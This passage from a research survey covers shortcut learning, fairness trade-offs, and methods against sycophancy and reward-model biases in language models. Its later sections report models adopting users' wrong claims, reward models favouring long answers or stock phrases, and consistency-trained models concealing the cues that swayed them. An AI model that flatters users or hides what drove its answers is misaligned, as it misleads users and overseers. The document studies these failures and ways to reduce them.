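| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, environments guessed | 67.2 | 17.8 |
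| Invariant risk minimisation, environments known | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL assumes that the ordinary network relies on the spurious feature. This was true on the first dataset, so EIIL did well, but on the second the same assumption led it to discard the core feature. Just Train Twice and SITAR also rely on assumptions about what a shortcut looks like, and they can fail in the same way.

Alavi makes this point using test accuracy. When an image's shape and colour point to different labels, the shape gives the correct label in one story and the colour gives it in the other. A classifier that labels such an image correctly in one story therefore labels it incorrectly in the other, so its accuracies on these images in the two stories always add up to 100%.

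Methods that rely on known environments, such as invariant risk minimisation, help only if the spurious features behave differently across those environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that without such differences, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. Data from a few clinics with very different habits can therefore be more informative than data from many similar ones. In one version of their model, halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed. They also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but, under an assumption about computational difficulty, no reasonably fast algorithm could.

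The missing information must come from another source. Lin and colleagues use additional records, such as the time or place of each observation, to infer useful environments. People can also supply the information directly. For example, a dermatologist knows that a frame is not a symptom. Tools such as SpRAy only suggest what to look at. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers on examples that contain a cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the model predicts the label associated with the cue unusually often, the method then tests the cue with edited text. This can show that a model relies on a word, but whether the model should rely on it depends on the task.

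### Which of these limits apply to erasure

The Whac-A-Mole effect should apply to erasure too. In Alavi's linear model, a feature that is missing from every image contributes nothing to the score, like a randomised feature with a weight of zero. Erasing the first shortcut in the example would therefore also leave a score of −0.35 when the second one misleads. The undersampling results show that deleting examples has this effect, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones. Some of Alavi's edits removed artifacts from individual pictures, but neither Alavi nor Li and colleagues tested erasing an artifact from every image, so the effect remains a prediction for inpainting.

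Faulty edits can be a bigger problem for erasure, because the editor also has to run on the images the model receives in use. Suppose an editor reverses the core feature in 10% of images. With balanced classes and full coverage, a linear model trained on these edits can still be right about every image with an intact core, so a clinic can give it unedited photographs. If the clinic has to run the same editor first, the model will misjudge the 10% of lesions whose core feature the editor reverses. Deleting a table column, cropping away an empty margin, or deleting whole examples doesn't involve this risk.

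Erasure also has the identification problem, because someone has to decide to remove the frame and keep the lesion. But developers who can locate the core feature don't need a complete list of artifacts. They can erase everything outside the lesion, or replace it with random backgrounds, which removes rulers, frames and unknown objects together. This would leave hairs across the lesion and camera traces in its pixels, and it might discard useful information in the surrounding skin.

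## When the biasing feature carries real information

Surrounding skin can be useful evidence, and so can a black frame. Suppose doctors at one hospital photograph most moles with an ordinary camera, but when a mole worries them they use a special camera that leaves a frame in the image. A frame is then a sign that a doctor was suspicious, and a model that uses it will be more accurate at that hospital. Developers give up this accuracy whether they erase the frame or train the model to ignore it.

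### The price of ignoring a good predictor

Take two equally common classes, a core feature that points to the right class 90% of the time, and a shortcut that does so 95% of the time. Suppose that their errors are independent within each class. The two features disagree in

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14%

of cases, and the shortcut is right in 9.5 of those 14 points. The most accurate predictor therefore always follows the shortcut, and the core feature affects only its confidence. The table shows what happens if the shortcut's reliability later changes.

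| How often the shortcut is right in use | Predictor that follows it | Predictor that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50%, association gone | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, association reversed | 5% | 90% |

Ignoring the shortcut lowers accuracy by 5 points if nothing changes and raises it by 85 if the association reverses. If the chance of a reversal is r, following the shortcut gives an expected accuracy of 0.95 − 0.90r, so ignoring it is better when r exceeds about 5.6%. If the association might disappear but not reverse, the threshold is 11%.

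Ignoring the shortcut does not always reduce accuracy. If the shortcut were right only 85% of the time, the best predictor would already follow the core feature whenever the two disagreed, so ignoring the shortcut would change its confidence but none of its answers.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for invariant risk minimisation, using text classifiers trained on nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Compared with ordinary training, the method lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of accuracy when the shortcut held and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed. By the same calculation as above, the chance of reversal needed to justify the method ranges from about 4% to 36%. The conditions suited the method because the researchers had made the shortcut's strength differ between the two training environments.

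They also inserted actors' names into film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman's mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. A strong invariance penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading name, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews. A developer who expects few misleading names would be better off with a weaker penalty or none.

### Removing a feature that adds no information

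In the example with two features, the shortcut helps because the core feature is sometimes wrong. Erasure can also reduce accuracy by damaging the core feature. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes another way removal can reduce accuracy, even when the core features determine the answer perfectly and are left intact.

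In their setting, the target y and the spurious feature s are both exact weighted sums of the core features z:

y = θ · z and s = β · z.

Anyone who knows z can calculate s, so s adds no information. But there are fewer training examples than features, which means many weightings fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

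Suppose that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂, and that the only training example has z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2.

- Without s, the model learns to predict 2z₁.
- With s, it learns to predict z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. This equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The training example contains no information about z₂. Without s, the model gives z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α, which would be close to the true weight of 2 only by chance. Removing s makes the model worse if α is between 0 and 4 and better outside that range.

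Adding a third core feature shows which groups lose accuracy. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with z = (1, 0, 0) as the only training example. The model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct coefficient for z₂ but the wrong sign for z₃. Removing s therefore harms groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper reverses these groups, but its equations give this result.) Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can increase the error even if s and y are statistically independent, so balancing the data is not a safeguard.

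Removal can also shift weight onto other spurious features. Suppose the same target comes with two of these, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. Training gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each, because splitting the weight keeps the sum of squared weights small. If the developer removes s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ rise to 1, and the model's implicit weight on z₂ goes from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. In Alavi's linear model of the Whac-A-Mole effect, by contrast, the remaining shortcut keeps its old weight and only loses the feature that offset it.

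### Who lost accuracy in the experiments

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks to tell whether celebrities in CelebA photographs were wearing lipstick. One network received a label for earrings as an extra input. They used 1,000 labelled photographs, and the table gives average accuracy in percent over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With earring label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
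|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the label lowered average accuracy by one point. Accuracy fell for people with both earrings and lipstick, or neither, and rose by as much as 26 points for people with only one of the two. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the experiment removed an extra input rather than every trace of the shortcut. In another test, the researchers removed a label for hair colour but kept the one for earrings. Accuracy in the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, which fits the argument about shifting weight.

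Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy. The network with the earring label predicted the answers for 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and a new network without that label was trained on these predictions and the original data. The extra examples cover directions in the data that the small labelled set misses. More labelled data should have a similar effect. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the biasing feature shrank as the training set grew.

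Replacing 17 identity terms with a marker in Wikipedia comments lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose 19 points on harmless ones and fell 40 points on toxic ones. Khani and Liang found that unlabelled data helped little here. Some remarks are toxic only when they concern certain groups, and some of the labels were biased.

### The cases for blindness and awareness

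The same choice arises with protected attributes such as sex and race, where accuracy is not the only concern. Blindness means that the decision doesn't use the attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this anti-classification and define it as

d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in protected attributes,

where d is the decision and x describes a person.

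An auditor can check this rule by reading the list of inputs, and a bank can explain it to a rejected applicant in one sentence. It also fits American constitutional law, under which courts more strictly examine government decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. In medicine, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* records the worry that doctors will judge patients by their group's average and that using race as a predictor makes a social category look biological.

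Sometimes a model performs almost as well without the biasing feature. A calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean used to give Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance than White women. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well.

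The argument for letting a model use group membership is that the same facts can mean different things in different groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's most talented students go into finance. An employer that looks for talent among finance students will pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignores group membership, even if it hires from both groups at equal rates.

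Dwork and colleagues propose that similar people should receive similar treatment:

distance between two people's outcomes ≤ distance between the two people.

The outcomes can be probabilities, such as a 60% chance of seeing an advertisement. The hard part is deciding how similar two people are for the task, and knowledge of the group informs that decision. Dwork and colleagues want the similarity measure to be public and open to challenge.

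In criminal justice, for example, women usually pose a lower risk of future violence than men with comparable criminal records, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that, for this reason, Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use separate tools for women.

Hiding an attribute also removes it only from the model's inputs, so even a predictor designed to be fair may reconstruct it from other features. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) cites a proof that the optimal fair predictor implicitly does this when the attribute is unavailable at prediction time.

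### A comparison on images

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, tested both ideas on CIFAR-10S, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In five classes, 95% of the images were in colour, and in the other five, 95% were in greyscale. The researchers tested every network on a full set of colour images and on the same images in greyscale.

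A network trained on the mixed data got 89.0% of the colour images right, while one trained only on greyscale images got 93.0%, even though colour should be an advantage. The first network had learned to associate colour with five of the classes.

For blindness, they used adversarial unlearning to hide from the network whether an image was in colour. They also tried two aware methods:

- **Joint classifier:** the network chooses among 20 answers, such as "colour dog" and "grey dog". The program divides each probability by how common that combination was in training, then adds up the two probabilities for each class.
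- **Separate classifiers:** one classifier trains on colour images and another on greyscale images, on top of a shared network. At test time, the program adds their scores.

They repeated the comparison on CelebA, where gender replaced colour as the biasing feature and the models had to recognise 34 attributes, such as smiling. They measured average precision, weighted so that men and women counted equally, and ran the joint classifier without the correction for how common each combination was.

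| Method | CIFAR-10S, accuracy | CelebA, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 74.7 |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Adversarial unlearning (confusion loss) | 83.8 | 71.9 |
| Joint classifier | 90.3 | 73.8 |
| Separate classifiers | 92.0 | 76.3 |

Training the model to ignore the biasing feature did worse than no remedy on both datasets. One reason may be that a network that recognises objects well almost inevitably represents colour. Even when a network had trained only on colour images, and so had no bias to learn, a simple classifier could use its features to tell colour from greyscale 82% of the time. Removing the colour information probably removes useful features too.

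Separate classifiers probably work because a class that is common in colour is rare in greyscale, so the two classifiers' preferences for common classes cancel out. The program adds the scores in the same way for every image, so it needs information about colour only during training. A lender could likewise use gender to train a model without asking applicants for their gender.

Wang and colleagues conclude that separate classifiers beat all the other techniques, but oversampling did better on CelebA. They explain that oversampling works well when the groups look similar, the skew is mild and the dataset is large. The results are therefore clearer evidence against this form of blindness than for any particular kind of awareness.

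### Hiding the group when outcomes differ

Theory gives another reason to expect poor results from hiding group membership. If nothing in the representation reveals the group, the model must give positive answers at the same rate in both groups, as with the full unlearning of frames. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, apply a known bound to this case:

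error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where π is the true share of positive cases in each group. With 83% of framed and 44% of unframed moles malignant, the two error rates in the annotated skin sample must add up to at least about 40%.

In their experiments, hiding group membership also made error rates less equal between groups. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income, AUC fell from 89% to 79%. Among people with the same true outcome, the gap in error rates between groups grew from 0.28 to 0.40. Hiding the group only among people with the same outcome worked much better, with an AUC of 86% and a gap of 0.08. But on data about crime in American communities, this conditional version widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. It can also hide real differences, for example if the patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of the disease.

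### When to ignore a feature, use it, or use it differently by group

Developers should ignore a feature if its link with the label could change without warning and the likely loss outweighs the gain, as in the calculation at the start. They also have reason to ignore it if the label records how people treated a group rather than what its members needed. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Accuracy was 76.8% with or without race as an input, but adding race raised White patients' average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points and lowered that of Black patients by 3.1 and Hispanic patients by 5.0. The label was the decision to admit. If staff were less likely to admit equally sick Black patients, race would help predict that decision,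 but no hospital should want a model to repeat the pattern. The data can't show whether this happened.

A feature may also stand in for something that developers can measure directly. In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) fitted equations for normal lung capacity on British data and also tested them on an American health survey. With only age, sex and height in the equation, adding race reduced the average error for Black Americans by 29.5%. Once the equation included sitting height and waist circumference, adding race reduced the error by only 0.9%. For Hispanic Americans, whom the British categories grouped under "Other", adding race to this fuller equation increased the error by 36%. Measuring the cause was thus generally more accurate and transferred better, but in the British data, adding race still reduced the error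 for Black adults by 40%.

Using the feature makes sense when the link is stable, the label measures the right thing and no better measurement is available. The gain in accuracy should also affect decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that race and ethnicity made risk estimates substantially more accurate but had only a modest clinical benefit. Most patients received the same screening recommendation either way, and for the rest, screening made relatively little difference. A hospital could reasonably decide that such a gain does not outweigh the objections to using race.

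Sometimes another feature means something different in each group, and the model should then treat it differently for each. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease within ten years, compared with White participants who did not. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported history made almost no difference. The researchers think a major reason is that family history is less reliably recorded for Black patients.

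A race-blind model has to use one ratio for everyone, here 1.26, and it underestimated the risk for Black participants. When the model could use race and weight family history separately for each group, Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall AUC hardly changed (60.6% to 61.3%), so a developer who looked only at AUC might have missed the effect on who gets screened. Separate weights also require enough data from each group. The smaller group in this study had more than 24,000 people, whereas the skin sample has only 104 benign moles with frames.

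## Language models and reward models that must ignore irrelevant cues

People who ask a chatbot a question often mention what they already believe, and their opinion can change the answer. *SyPS* (2026) notes that real users rarely describe a situation neutrally and may express confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A program that deleted all such phrases would sometimes delete the question itself, for instance when a user asks what is wrong with their own reasoning. Other cues are impossible to delete, because every answer has some length and layout. Developers therefore mostly leave the cues in and train the model to respond to the content.

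### Sycophancy and reward models

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tailor its responses to a user's view even when that view isn't objectively correct. The problem varies widely by model and cue. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), researchers took questions that chat models answered correctly and added a cue pointing to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 4% to 98% of cases.

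One likely source is the reward model, a program that scores how good an answer to a given prompt is. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The usual formula turns the two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(answer 1 is preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with the same function σ as in Alavi's linear model.

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so any irrelevant feature that raises the score becomes more common. Agreeing with the user can be one such feature. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

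Best-of-N sampling shows how a small error in the reward model can grow. The chatbot writes N answers, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that 5% of the answers begin with a stock phrase and the reward model always scores these above the rest. The share of returned answers with the phrase is then

1 − 0.95^N,

which is 34% for N = 8 and 96% for N = 64. If developers train the chatbot on the returned answers, it will use the phrase even without the selection step.

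### Attaching opinions to true and false claims

Wei and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a family of Google language models. All but the smallest almost always rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user claimed to agree with such a sum, though, the models tended to agree too.

To correct this, the researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims. For example, "this movie is great" gives the true claim that its sentiment is positive and the false claim that it is not. They put each claim into a template in which an invented professor agrees or disagrees with it. The table shows the answer they trained the models to give.

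| | User agrees with the claim | User disagrees with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Agree | Agree |
| Claim is false | Disagree | Disagree |

If the four cells are equally common, "agree" is the right answer half the time, whatever the user thinks. This applies class-wide insertion to text, with the user's opinion replacing the frame and the truth of the claim replacing the diagnosis. As with random backgrounds, every example contains the cue, so the model can't use its absence as evidence.

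A model can learn this rule only if it can tell the true claims from the false ones, because otherwise the correct answers look random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the claims that each model misjudged when the prompt contained no opinion. With this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all the false sums despite the user's opinion, but it behaved erratically without the filter. The smallest model began to accept every false sum, perhaps because it had only been guessing which claims were true.

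On political and other questions with no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. However, the prompts with false sums introduce the user in almost the same words as the training template, so success on them doesn't show that the models would ignore an opinion expressed more naturally. The tests of pasted frames share this weakness.

### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

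Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) doesn't need to know which answers are correct. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, describe the procedure:

1. Ask the model a question without a cue and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue, such as a user's remark that a certain option seems right. Choose the option at random, so that the remark is sometimes correct.
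3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

This trains directly for invariance, like the logit pairing Garg and colleagues used for toxic comments. It doesn't correct the model's mistakes on the clean questions, because the model's own answers to them are the targets.

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo using only suggested answers as cues, then tested it on new tasks with nine kinds of cue. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained the same amount on questions without cues.

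| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square beside one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Wrong answer already in the conversation | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Past bets whose outcomes matched the odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
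| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of untrained cues by 37% on average. The control reduced the untrained average by 12%, so about a third of that improvement came from further training itself. When the training data used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, BCT reduced the effect of untrained cues by only 20%. BCT hardly reduced the effect of the order of the options, and Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the order involves no piece of text that the model could learn to ignore.

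BCT can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) found that when a cue had changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned the cue much less often. The paper's alternative, rate matching, rewards a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it, and does not constrain the wording of the response. In one comparison, models trained with rate matching mentioned the cue more often than models trained with BCT, and the method worked about as well on cues not used in training.

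### Matching outputs or activations

A developer can also demand consistency inside the network. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduce activation consistency training (ACT), which minimises

average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖².

Here h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers all layers and the text at the end that both prompts share. Unlike the methods based on concept activation vectors, ACT doesn't require an estimate of the cue's direction.

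The researchers first tested the idea without training, by replacing a small model's activations with those from the clean prompt. The model avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, up from 49%. They then trained five models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model did not follow a user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on the same general-knowledge test without suggestions.

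| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Both methods improved the four Gemma models' scores by 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five, BCT added 3 points, while ACT lowered accuracy and its gain was within the margin of error. The source of the target answers mattered more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed wrong suggestions more often than it had before training.

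Using a model's own answers is risky if the model already behaves badly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. They then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. Ordinary chatbots are less extreme than these models, so the figures are not an estimate of the usual effect.

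### Cues in new places and cues that are right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 questions and always placed the user's suggestion before the question.

All four methods reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but the improvement depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. Each method removed 80% to 100% of the effect when the suggestion came first, as in training, but ACT and attention matching removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. A version of BCT that varied the suggestion's position also worked on suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the improvement for suggestions at the start.

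Training also weakened the mechanism that carried such cues to the answer but did not remove it. Earlier work had traced this mechanism to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

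The methods also reduced the influence of correct suggestions. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, suggestions of the right answer lost about as much influence as suggestions of another wrong answer. An invariant model can't benefit from a correct suggestion, and whether that is a loss depends on how reliable users are.

Suppose a model gives option A a 50% chance and option B 30%, with 10% each for C and D, and the user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other three options, the suggestion multiplies the odds of B against A by

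0.80 / (0.20/3) = 12.

B becomes seven times as likely as A, so the model should change its answer. If users are right only 25% of the time, the factor is 1 and the suggestion provides no evidence. The two answers are equally likely when users are right about 36% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues tried, without success, to teach this kind of weighing by using the same formula to produce target answers for BCT. The models kept more of the benefit of correct suggestions than after ordinary BCT, but they also resisted wrong ones less, so the formula had mostly weakened the training. Correcting the targets with the true labels didn't solve the problem either.

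### Rewarding correct answers under balanced cues

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. They added claims such as "90% of people choose B" to the questions. The claimed majority was right in half of the examples and wrong in the other half, so it was no guide to the answer when there were two options, as in their tests. With four options, a cue that is right half the time would still be informative. Apart from a bonus for the correct format, the rewards were:

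| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 1 + γ₁ | −γ₁ if the model follows the majority |
| Majority is right | 1 | −γ₂ |

Wang and colleagues write that the best strategy is to ignore the majority entirely. When there are two options and the model is unsure of the answer, this is true only if γ₂ = 2γ₁. If γ₂ is smaller, the model earns more on average by opposing the majority.

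The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, before and after training. With no cue present, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4%.

| Cue | Cue is right | Cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority (used in training) | 83.8 → 91.9 | 70.1 → 83.3 |
| Claimed authority | 82.5 → 87.9 | 73.1 → 75.6 |
| Irrelevant distraction | 78.8 → 77.5 | 45.9 → 85.0 |

The model became better at resisting wrong majorities without losing accuracy when the majority was right. The large gain on distractions is less certain. The starting figures for distractions are the same as those for the validation questions, which cover other subjects and otherwise gave quite different results, so they may be a copying error. After training, the model was more accurate when the distraction was wrong than when it was right, which could mean it had learned to oppose distractions slightly.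 Training didn't help with the order of the options, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right answer came second.

Training had to balance right and wrong cues. When Wang and colleagues used only wrong majorities in training, the model kept its original answer under a wrong majority 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%. But it had also learned to treat a majority's support for an answer as a sign that the answer was wrong, so under a right majority it kept its original answer only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%.

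### Resisting users and ignoring good sources

Experiments on larger models also link resisting users' claims with resisting good information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models, Opus and Sonnet. They added a claim to each question and attributed it to either the user or a source such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed apparently reliable sources more often than users. The results changed little when the prompt said that only an independent grader, rather than the user, would read the answer, which suggests that the models weren't simply trying to please the user.

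Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same claims came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so the less sycophantic model also did not adopt many useful corrections.

Instructions to avoid sycophancy lowered both figures within each model, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed about the same, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. None of these interventions was consistency training, but together with the results of Gupta and colleagues, they suggest that a developer should test how a model responds to correct suggestions and reliable sources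 as well as to wrong opinions.

### Pairing answers across prompts

Reward models also need protection from irrelevant cues, because a model that favours long answers can appear to judge quality well. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of their 700,000 answer pairs.

Their method adds comparisons between answers to different prompts, using these rules:

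| Answers compared for a prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Both were written for it | The original preference |
| Only one was written for it | That answer wins |
| Neither was written for it | Tie |

Every answer can now appear as a winner for its own prompt and as a loser for another. In the added comparisons with a winner, the longer answer should therefore win about half the time. The full method creates eight of these for every original pair, along with six ties. Among all comparisons with a winner, the longer answer then wins

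(0.60 + 8 × 0.50) / 9 ≈ 51%

of the time. The same reasoning applies to bold text, stock phrases and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, so nobody has to list them. In practice, the team kept only added examples that an ordinary reward model judged poorly, which gave 2.4 million examples in all.

Liu and colleagues argue that this training removes the effect of such artifacts entirely, but the data don't guarantee that, because the longer answer still wins 60% of the time when both answers fit the prompt. A reward model could learn to check relevance first and then use length to choose between two relevant answers.

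The method still raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). In another test, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. In best-of-N sampling, the new reward model selected answers with this phrase less often than the ordinary one did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective.

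### Changing the quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which adds training examples in which the core feature changes. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

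These edits can introduce a new shortcut, because a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also pairs both versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither version answers that question, so the reward model shouldn't prefer the longer one. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with perfect edits, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

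The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. The scores differ from those in the original RRM experiment because the training data differ.

| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

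Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on prompts and answers altered by, for example, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other two on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy on the altered text was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of its lead comes from higher general accuracy rather than lower sensitivity to the alterations. Some of that accuracy may come from the stronger model that wrote the edits. When a weaker model wrote them, Crome's average was 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

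### Removing the effect of length

Length is easy to measure, so developers can also target it directly. A length penalty changes the score to

adjusted score = score − α · length.

The developer has to choose α, and a single value can't suit every prompt, because some questions need long answers. The developer could instead balance the preference data. If the longer answer wins in 60% of 700,000 pairs, deleting 140,000 of those 420,000 pairs would make longer and shorter winners equally common. This would keep 80% of the data and, unlike RRM, remove the association between length and winning among answers to the same prompt. It would leave any preference for bold text or stock phrases in place. Liu and colleagues mention matching the artifacts in the two answers as future work.

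They tested ODIN, a method that splits the reward model's score into a length part and a quality part and trains the quality part to be uncorrelated with length. They trained chatbots with three reward models and compared the chatbots' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

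| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
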